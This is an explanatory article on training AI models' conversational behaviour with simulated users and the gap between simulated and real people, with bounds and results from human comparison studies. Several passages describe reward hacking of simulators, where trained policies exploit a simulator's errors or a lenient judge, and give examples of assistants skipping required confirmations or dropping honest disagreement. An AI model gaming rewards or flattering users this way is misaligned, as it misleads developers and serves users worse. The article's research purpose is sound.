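# Training social alignment behaviour on simulated humans and transferring it to real people

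## What it means to train social behaviour on simulated people

AI assistants built on large language models get much of their conversational manner from practice, after the initial training on text. Developers increasingly have them practise with a user simulator, a program that writes the human side of the conversation and is today usually another language model. Other programs score the conversation, and training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes this as a way to improve assistants before real users meet them. So far, whether a manner that works on a simulator also works on people seems to depend a good deal on the simulator.

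Social alignment behaviour is behaviour towards people that is good or bad depending on how they react. The answer to a sum, by contrast, is right or wrong no matter who asked. Examples of social alignment behaviour include asking a question before answering, declining a request well and disagreeing honestly. In an example from *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid, so the assistant has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. An assistant that points out a flaw in someone's business plan, then drops the point as soon as the person sounds annoyed, has failed to disagree honestly, and the failure shows only in its second reply.

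### Why fixed questions and answers fall short

The standard way to tune an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this ranking makes assistants assume what users mean instead of asking. Annotators tend to prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question that has not yet helped the user. When given a question that depended on the meaning of "football", GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one meaning and answered.

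Their remedy is to rank responses only after one more exchange with the user. They took search questions for which annotators had recorded different correct answers, and simulated a user looking for each answer. Each user responded to the clarifying question, and the question's score was the share of users who then got the answer they were looking for. Ties went to the direct answer, so an unnecessary question was not preferred. Models trained on these rankings scored 4 to 5% higher on F1, which measures how well answers match the expected ones, than models trained on ordinary rankings. A language model also played the users in the test, so we can't yet tell much about whether the gain would hold with real people.

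Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, put the point generally. An assistant can write a good introduction, then a good list of conclusions, and leave the user with an article that does not hang together. They therefore define the value of a reply *m*, given the user's goal *g*, as the expected score of the whole conversation:

value(*m*) = E[ score(conversation so far + *m* + what follows, given *g*) ]

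The expectation is an average over the ways the conversation might continue. It cannot be calculated from a log of real conversations, because the log contains only one continuation, written by a person who was answering a different assistant's reply.

Logs of real conversations are a stronger alternative to simulators than this suggests. The best-known public set is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, about 41% of them longer than one exchange. People agreed to be recorded in return for free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a small assistant to write single next replies in these conversations, without a simulator. They tested it on WildBench, a benchmark of held-out WildChat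 conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. It performed about as well as the assistant trained with their most realistic simulator (a win rate of 49.3% ± 2.8 points) and beat every assistant trained with a less realistic one.

That test suits the log-trained assistant because having asked something earlier brings no benefit in it. In full simulated conversations, the assistant from the most realistic simulator came out ahead with every test partner, though only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The best of the assistants from other simulators fell as much as 4.1 points behind the log-trained assistant. These results suggest that training with a partner that reacts is useful if it reacts roughly as people do. Training on single logged replies also gives the assistant no incentive to ask first, because it receives the reward before the user answers.

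### One training episode

Suh and colleagues use a typical training loop. A language model first summarizes in one line what the person wanted from each WildChat conversation, for instance to rewrite a text more concisely. For each episode, the training program draws one of these goals and puts it in the simulator's instructions, but doesn't give it to the assistant. The simulator writes an opening message (in most variants, the program uses the real person's opening message instead), the assistant replies, and the simulator responds. This repeats until the simulator emits an end marker or the conversation reaches five rounds. 91% of WildChat conversations fit within that limit.

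Two other language models then act as LLM judges. Each scores the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The judges receive the hidden goal, so they can check whether the assistant found out what the user wanted. Their rubric covers fit with the goal, usefulness and clarity, but not honesty, so the assistant learns to disagree with a user only where the judges count disagreement as help.

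Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the scores to change the assistant's behaviour. The assistant makes several attempts from the same starting point, and an attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation. The algorithm then makes everything the assistant wrote in an above-average attempt more likely and everything it wrote in a below-average attempt less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, and GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group's average instead.

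Every reply in a conversation receives the conversation's final score, so a question in the first round gets credit for the better answer it made possible in the third. Because this credit is crude, the method needs many conversations to average out the noise. Suh and colleagues ran five conversations from each of 64 starting points at every step, for about 300 steps. Each run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors.

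In reinforcement learning, the assistant's rule for choosing its next reply is the policy, and the user is the environment, which determines what happens after each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups user simulators with models that predict the next web page or the output of a computer terminal. User simulators are harder to check than these other models because a command has a definite output, whereas there is rarely a single correct way for a person to respond to a reply.

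The reward can come from checking a database instead of from a judge, as in τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. In one task the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The assistant has the shop's rules and software tools but can't see the simulator's instructions. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its messages included the figures Davis needed. This check is quick and objective, but it doesn't measure manners. Yao and colleagues concede that an assistant could break the rules by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

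*MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the successor to τ-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support would. According to *J-tau* (2026), some tasks remain unsolvable or lack a unique right outcome, even after revisions. τ-bench began as a test, but *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a line of training environments with simulated users, including SWEET-RL for collaborative assistants and UserRL for tool-using ones.

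### Kinds of simulated user

The most common simulator is a role-play simulator, which is a general assistant model instructed to act as a user. Suh and colleagues, using a prompt from Wu and colleagues, tell the model that it is a human and not an AI, that it should keep its early demands vague to save effort, and that it should make occasional mistakes. Role-play simulators are popular largely because building one requires no human data.

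A persona prompt adds a description of a particular person. Suh and colleagues drew personas at random from a small pool that included an impatient user, one who wanders off the subject and one who mistypes about every fifth word. Personas can also be matched to the topic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares a bare "human user" with a more specific persona, such as a newly diagnosed adult for a conversation about managing diabetes. Personas slightly complicate GRPO because all attempts in a group have to face the same one. Otherwise, the advantage would measure how difficult the persona was.

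A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on messages from real users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles in 343,951 WildChat conversations, so that the model learned to predict the user's messages from the assistant's. A conversation of *K* rounds yields *K* + 1 training examples, the last of which teaches the model to end the conversation. Naous and colleagues also gave the model a one-line summary of the user's goal, because they found that a simulator with no goal was hard to steer and one given every detail just repeated them. Newer designs combine methods. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, starts from human conversations and adds reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of user behaviour.

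A fine-tuned simulator can only imitate the people in its data, and WildChat's users are people who used a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a sample of their English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing, mostly creative writing. The later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but has huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that was not really conversation.

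### Why simulate, and since when

Suh and colleagues paid each participant in their human trial $10 for an expected forty-minute session. At that rate, the conversations in a single training run would cost about a million dollars and take 67,000 hours of people's time, and they made sixteen runs. GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point, and a person who has already had a conversation will not respond the same way the second time. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, cite fatigue and learning effects as reasons why studies with real users need new participants for each round. Training on real people could also harm them, because reinforcement learning tries bad replies as well as good ones, and an assistant should not test these on people in distress before it has learned how to answer them.

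Training dialogue systems on simulated users is older than large language models. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) credits Eckert and colleagues with the first user simulator, from 1997. Early simulators of this type chose the user's next move from statistics on the preceding moves, and *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) notes that the user's goal changed as the dialogue went on. In the 2000s, spoken-dialogue researchers used rules to keep the goal consistent. The agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann and colleagues (2007) kept a stack of things the user still had to say, and added or removed items as the system responded. Writing the rules took expert labour and, as *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) found, even a restaurant search had many corner cases. Researchers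 therefore also trained neural simulators on recorded dialogues. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) combined the two approaches, using rules to choose the move and a network to put it into words. Large language models made it possible to simulate users without rules or recordings, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls prompting them the dominant approach. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) had already named the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training dialogue systems this way.

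### Gap and transfer

Roboticists, who train controllers in physics simulators for similar reasons of safety and scarce data, have a definition for that gap. In the form that Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, give it, the sim-to-real gap of a policy is

G(policy) = score in simulation − score in reality

with the same measure on both sides. For an assistant, the score in reality is its score with people. Transfer means that an improvement learned in simulation is still there with people. The gap compares one policy in two settings, while transfer compares two policies, before and after training, in the setting that counts.

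Results with simulated users can differ greatly from results with real users. Suppose conversations are scored out of 100 for whether the user got what they came for, and a developer tries two training runs with the same simulator, whose users are a little more patient than real ones.

| Assistant | With the simulator | With people | Gap | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 55 | 5 | – |
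| After run A | 90 | 67 | 23 | +12 |
| After run B | 64 | 55 | 9 | 0 |

Run A leaves by far the larger gap, and people are much better off with it. Run B has a modest gap and did nothing for them. Subtracting the first row from either of the others gives the general relation:

growth of the gap = gain in simulation − gain with people

For run A, the gap grew by 30 − 12 = 18. This growth is the part of the simulated improvement that did not carry over to real people. Training helps people as long as the gap grows by less than the simulated gain. If it grows by more, people get a worse assistant than before, but a developer who sees only the simulator's scores will still see an improvement.

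Published studies seldom allow this calculation. Suh and colleagues had judges score the simulated conversations from 0 to 10 but had human participants choose between two replies, and a preference cannot be subtracted from a score. Such a trial can still show whether the training transfers, by testing whether people prefer the trained assistant to the one it started from. In their trial, the result depended on the simulator. Training with a role-playing model raised the judges' scores considerably, but people had no clear preference between the trained assistant and the original. They did prefer the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator.

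## How a simulator's errors become errors in the trained behaviour

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a Markov decision process. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The user acts as the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the result. Training with a user simulator replaces the real transition function with an imitation, so the assistant learns whatever scores well with the imitation.

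### Four places where simulation and reality differ

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mismatches between simulation and reality according to whether they occur in observation, action, transition or reward. It takes this scheme from the survey by Da and colleagues and applies it to agents built on language models.

An agent's observations in simulation can differ from those in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that many simulators add the same simple random noise to every sensor reading, whereas the errors of a real depth camera vary with distance and surface. An assistant observes the user's words, which in reality may contain typing errors, be wrongly transcribed from speech or be in an unfamiliar language. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents had to turn a user's request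 into a software command. When the request was in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields where the software required English.

A simulator can leave out how actions change before they reach the environment. In most robot simulators, a motor produces the commanded force at once, while real motors lag. Similarly, a simulated user receives all of an 800-word reply immediately, but a real person may skim it on a phone and miss the warning in the last paragraph. Training with the simulator therefore doesn't reward the assistant for putting the warning first.

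A simulator can also respond to an action differently from the real environment. Simulators often reduce the contact between a gripper and an object to a few points with simple friction, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a conversational example in which an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit and ask for another, but a sycophantic simulator accepts it and compliments the assistant.

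Rewards can also differ between simulation and reality. Robot simulators may compute them from information that a real robot lacks, such as exact collision data. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues point to rewards that count only correct answers and ignore waiting time and cost.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's score with the simulator can be from its score with people:

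|score with people − score with simulator| ≤ R_max × sum of (H − i) × δ_i, for i = 0 to H − 1

*H* is the number of turns, and *i* numbers them from 0. Each turn consists of a reply and the user's response. The score is the expected total reward over all turns. R_max is the maximum absolute reward for one turn.

The simulator's error at turn *i*, written δ_i (delta), measures how much its next message differs in probability from a real person's. For a conversation between the policy and a person, up to the assistant's reply at turn *i*, each possible next message has one probability with the person and another with the simulator. The absolute differences between these probabilities are added up, and δ_i is the average of this sum over the policy's conversations with people. For example, if people reject a flawed edit 95% of the time and accept it 5% of the time, while the simulator rejects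 it 90% of the time and accepts it 10% of the time, the two differences are 0.05 each, so δ is 0.1. δ ranges from 0 for a perfect simulator to 2 for one that never sends a message a person might send.

The proof compares the collection of conversations the policy has with people to the collection it has with the simulator, using the same distance measure as δ.

1. The distance starts at 0, because both collections begin in the same way.
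2. The policy follows the same rule in both, so its replies add no distance.
3. The users' responses at turn *i* add at most δ_i. Passing both collections through the same user could not move them further apart, so any new distance comes from the difference between the simulator and people.
4. After turn *i*, the distance is therefore at most δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_i.
5. The average reward for that turn can differ by at most R_max times this distance.
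6. Adding up the turns, δ_0 counts in all *H* of them, δ_1 in *H* − 1, and the last δ only once. This is where the weight (*H* − *i*) comes from.

An early error therefore does more damage than a late one, because the rest of the conversation builds on a response that a real person might not have given. The theorem uses the same reward function for simulated and real people, so any error in the reward is additional.

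If δ is 0.1 at every turn and R_max is 1, the bound is 0.1 × *H*(*H* + 1)/2. Each turn's reward lies between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2*H*.

| Turns | Largest possible difference | Bound by adding errors | Bound by tracking overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 39 | 78 | 78 | 45.1 |

The bound grows with the square of the length. As a share of the largest possible difference, it rises from 15% at 5 turns to about 53% at 20 and 100% at 39, where it no longer rules anything out. This happens whenever *H* + 1 reaches 4/δ. A simulator with a δ of 0.5 reaches that point in 7 turns, the longest conversation that Wang and colleagues allow in training.

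The last column of the table comes from a more careful argument. Wang and colleagues' theorem is related to the simulation lemma, a 2002 result about policies in imperfect models. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that adding up errors overstates the drift in long runs, because the total misplaced probability can exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two collections. If δ is at most 0.1 after every possible conversation, and not just on average, each turn preserves at least 95% of the overlap, so at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, remains after 20 turns.

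Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches their limit. In a conversational version, a real user would have a 5% chance at each turn of losing trust in the assistant for good, while the simulated user would never lose it. If each turn earns a reward of 1 when the user is trusting and −1 when the user is distrustful, the expected total over 20 turns is 15.6 higher with the simulated user.

Many training loops, including that of Suh and colleagues, score only the finished conversation. The same steps then give a bound of R_max × (δ_0 + … + δ_{H−1}), which grows in proportion to the conversation's length. This growth is slower, but a single final score also has a smaller range than a total over many turns. With a δ of 0.1, five rounds and a judge's score from 0 to 10, the gap could be as large as 2.5 points. After 20 rounds, the bound would cover the whole scale.

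Real gaps may be much smaller than the bound, because errors can cancel out or concern things that don't matter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it may still give every policy the right score. Much of the variation in how people word things is similarly irrelevant. If people write "ok thx" where the simulator writes "Thank you, that helps!", δ can be close to 2, which makes the bound useless for a conversation of any length. Grouping messages by their function, such as accepting or rejecting, would reduce δ, but this is legitimate only if the wording within a group affects neither the assistant's later replies nor the score.

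The bound also applies to only one policy. Since δ is an average over that policy's conversations with people, a value from before training doesn't carry over to the trained policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this with a term for the distance between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the simulator's data. For a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, the chatbots in the logs are the policy that collected the data.

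### The cost of choosing a policy in simulation

Developers want to know how much people lose when the simulator decides which policy wins. Suppose the gap is at most *e*, in either direction, for every policy that training could produce. Call the policy with the best simulated score S and the policy that is best with people P. Lobel and Parr's argument then takes three steps:

- With people, S scores at least its simulated score minus *e*.
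- The simulated score of S is at least as high as that of P.
- The simulated score of P is at least its score with people minus *e*.

So S scores at most 2*e* lower than P with people. Suppose *e* is 5 points out of 100. P scores 80 with people and 75 in simulation, while S scores 71 with people and 76 in simulation. The developer picks S, and people get an assistant that is 9 points worse than P.

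Conversely, *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) explains that if the chosen policy is far from the best, the model must have either overrated some policy or underrated the best one. Underrating is harder to notice, because a developer who relies on simulated scores never tries the underrated policy on people. For example, if a simulated user gives every detail in the first message, clarifying questions look like a waste of time. Training then removes the questions, so the developer gets no data on how people would have answered them. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in retail, where a shop that sells out can't tell from its sales whether people would have bought more.

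The guarantee of 2*e* needs a limit on the gap for every policy that training could reach, and measuring one or two policies doesn't provide that. It can also be too pessimistic. If a simulator overrates all policies by 20 points, *e* is 20, but the ranking is correct and nobody loses anything. What matters is how much the gap differs between policies:

loss from choosing S ≤ gap of S − gap of P

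As S has the higher simulated score, it can be worse with people only if its gap is larger.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

A policy's score with simulated humans is its score with real people plus the gap between the two. Training optimises only the total, so it rewards an increase in the gap as much as an equal improvement with real people.

A policy can score best in simulation partly by chance. If 100 policies would all score 50 with people, and a simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest simulated score will average about 62.5, and all of the excess over 50 will be error.

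Reinforcement learning also searches for behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains an odd phrase that makes the simulated person say the problem is solved. The attempt gets a high score, so training makes the phrase more likely, and it soon appears in most conversations. Dann and colleagues therefore argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator. A model can be 99% accurate and still fail at a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

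They measure the danger with a coverage constant, κ (kappa), which is the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the policy than in the simulator's data. Their upper limit on the gap is proportional to κ times the simulator's average error on that data. Suppose a simulator responds wrongly only to confident false answers, which make up 1% of the replies in its data. An assistant that gives only confident false answers will trigger the error 100 times as often as it occurs in the data.

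Dann and colleagues also prove that any policy's gap is at most proportional to the score of a policy whose reward is the simulator's error. A developer could therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for the errors, and then correct them. In continuous control experiments, their approach reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. With a user simulator, however, the policy would have to search in conversations with real people, learning to provoke reactions the simulator fails to predict.

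*LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a system for generating customer-service tasks, reports a case of "user-simulator hacking". One agent trained with a simulator at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a language model's wording vary very little. It earned higher rewards, and sooner, than an agent trained with a simulator at a temperature of 1. But its performance on the successor to τ-bench deteriorated during training, while the other agent's held up. A predictable simulator is probably easier to exploit because the same trick works every time. This test also uses simulated users, so it shows over-specialization but not what would happen with people. In the trial by Suh and colleagues, higher scores with a role-play simulator brought no clear benefit to people. That result fits the same explanation, although a preference test cannot show which errors were responsible.

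A simulator can become better at prediction and still train worse policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) briefly trained 18 copies of a neural-network simulator on new data from the physics model that served as the test environment. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk, but those trained in 13 of the copies failed. Singh tested one type of robot on flat ground, only in simulation, and the planned tests of which accuracy checks predict good policies were inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a user simulator only by how well it predicts the next message.

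Training does not require a perfect simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can transfer if it is robust to the differences between the simulator and the real world, and that drone controllers trained with the help of simulation have beaten human champions in races.

### Why people are harder to simulate than physics

The friction between a robot's foot and the floor does not depend on what the robot says, or on whether it has been right before. An engineer can measure friction while one controller is running and use the measurement to train another. A robot's behaviour does affect some physical conditions. Violent movement heats its motors and drains its battery, and Aljalbout and colleagues count both effects among the causes of the gap between simulation and reality. But engineers can measure the physical quantities that these effects depend on. The simulator Singh tested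 describes the robot's state with 45 numbers.

People's responses depend on what they think the assistant means and on their opinion of it. "This is a strong plan" may persuade someone if the assistant criticized their last two plans, but they may ignore the comment if the assistant praised their last ten. People can also adapt when training changes the assistant's habits, so a simulator that was accurate for the old assistant can mispredict how people respond to the new one.

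People could arguably be modelled like physics, with fixed rules, if the state included enough information. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user's next message depends only on the conversation so far. Under that assumption, a complete account of how people respond to every possible conversation would be valid for every assistant. But no data set contains every possible conversation, and people also bring expectations from earlier conversations, which the transcript doesn't show.

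Logs also make it hard to separate a user's traits from their reactions to the assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that if the assistant in the logs gave unhelpful answers, an annotator who reads the whole conversation may label the user "easily frustrated". A simulator trained with that label can produce angry messages even when a new assistant answers perfectly.

In the paper's numerical example, an assistant recommends each of two products half the time. Users buy the better product 80% of the time when it is recommended and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would succeed with 80% of real users. But a simulator that first draws the outcome at the logged rate and then writes messages to match would still show a 50% success rate. Training with this simulator would therefore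 not reward the assistant for recommending the better product over the worse one.

Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest describing simulated users only by traits they have before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting frustration develop in response to what the assistant does. Even the one-line goals that Suh and colleagues extract from finished WildChat conversations may not fully meet this standard, because what people end up asking for can depend on what the chatbot offered them.

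## How closely persona-prompted models behave like real people

To measure a simulator's errors, researchers can put a person in its place and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks by Yao and colleagues. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customers that a language model normally plays, such as one who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, for 495 conversations in total. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. Most were role-play simulators, and four were models fine-tuned to simulate users or to sound human. Every customer, human or simulated, dealt with the same assistant,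 GPT-5.2.

### Scoring the resemblance

Zhou and colleagues compare the customers' messages on four dimensions of behaviour:

- Communication style covers how long, polite and varied the messages are, including the share with three words or fewer.
- Information pattern covers how much customers reveal and how early, including the share of their words that falls in their first two messages.
- Clarification covers how often customers sound unsure or certain, ask questions, or challenge the assistant with something like "are you sure?"
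- Error reaction covers how often they show emotion, make accusations or change their approach.

A program counts these behaviours by matching word lists and text patterns. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient then turns each pair of rates into a score, where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. A simulator that matches people's rate scores 100, and one that does something twice as often as people scores 67. The score for a dimension is the average over its measures.

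The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked the assistant to clarify something in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0 despite the small difference. The score also ignores timing, so a simulator that complains as often as people do gets a perfect score even if it complains at the wrong moments.

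Outcome calibration measures whether the assistant succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level, and average these differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The assistant completes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with the simulator, but 80% and 40% with people. The overall success rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 10 points.

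The sixth component compares language models' ratings of the conversations with the participants' own. After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about whether the assistant had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. The score is lower when the models' ratings differ more from the participants'.

The User-Sim Index is the unweighted average of the six scores. People score 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compare the groups of participants with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The table's outcomes column is 100 minus the calibration error in points.

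| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
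| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

Simulators differ from people most in style, where the best of the 31 scores only 60.8. Some of this difference probably doesn't matter for training, since one of the style measures counts dashes. Short messages matter more, because the assistant has to infer what the user left out.

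The simulators hardly differ in the outcomes column. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays the customer, the assistant's success rates are as close to its rates with real people as those from another group of people are, yet the model behaves less like a real customer than almost any other in the table. A developer who checked only success rates would choose it as the best of the 31.

### Customers who make it easy

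People wrote shorter messages than GPT-4o did, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, the assistant asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the assistant failed to find the account. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number, and the assistant found the order immediately. GPT-4o needed three turns, while the participant needed eight.

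UserLM-8B, the simulator that Naous and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat, included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message, while people included 2.6. It also expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. GPT-4o instead sounded unsure twice as often as people did.

Simulated customers were also more forgiving. In an airline task where the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the assistant to add three bags to a booking for a different route. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to a new approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who used more accusatory language. These counts cover every message, whether or not the assistant had just made a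 mistake, so they reflect the tone of the conversations better than reactions to errors.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". An assistant that trains with simulated customers like these seldom has to draw out missing details or calm someone down, so it gets little reward for doing either.

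GPT-5.1's simulated ratings of the assistant were also higher than participants' ratings, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the assistant had completed the task.

The assistant did worse with each of the four fine-tuned models than with people, making them an exception to the easy mode. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated scripts, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the fine-tuned simulator that produced a better assistant in the trial by Suh and colleagues had a one-line goal, a setup much closer to the conversations it learned from.

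### Capable models as simulators

These differences have not consistently shrunk as models have improved. They did shrink among OpenAI's models, whose index scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But scores fell from 74.7 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant and five of the simulators, the ranking stayed largely the same. The study predates the current generation of models, but its results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will simulate users more realistically.

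Nobody has established why persona-prompted models differ from real people. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggest that one cause is training models to be helpful and harmless. This often makes them cheerful too, which leaves them badly suited to playing someone depressed or disagreeable. Better instruction-following may also make the simulation less realistic, because a model that never overlooks a detail of its script is unlike most people.

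Zhou and colleagues tested a seemingly obvious remedy, a more detailed persona prompt, with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Drawing on their own findings, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
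| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt improved politeness and the pacing of information, but it doubled the expressions of uncertainty and roughly halved the emotion, despite the instruction to show frustration. Part of the fall in the index comes from the way Dice treats rare behaviours, since the small drop in emotion alone lowers that measure by about 30 points. The rise in calibration error from 18 to 29 points is harder to dismiss. This was one prompt for one model, so better prompts may exist, but a developer can't tell from the instructions alone which behaviours will change and in which direction.

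### A second comparison, in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), two months before Zhou and colleagues. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

The first experiment changed only the simulator and used all 115 retail tasks. The assistant succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. So if two developers test their assistants with different simulators, a difference of about nine points may be due entirely to the simulators.

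As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated customers were too polite. They used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The simulator was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, and 18.9 points for both speakers of African American English and participants from India.

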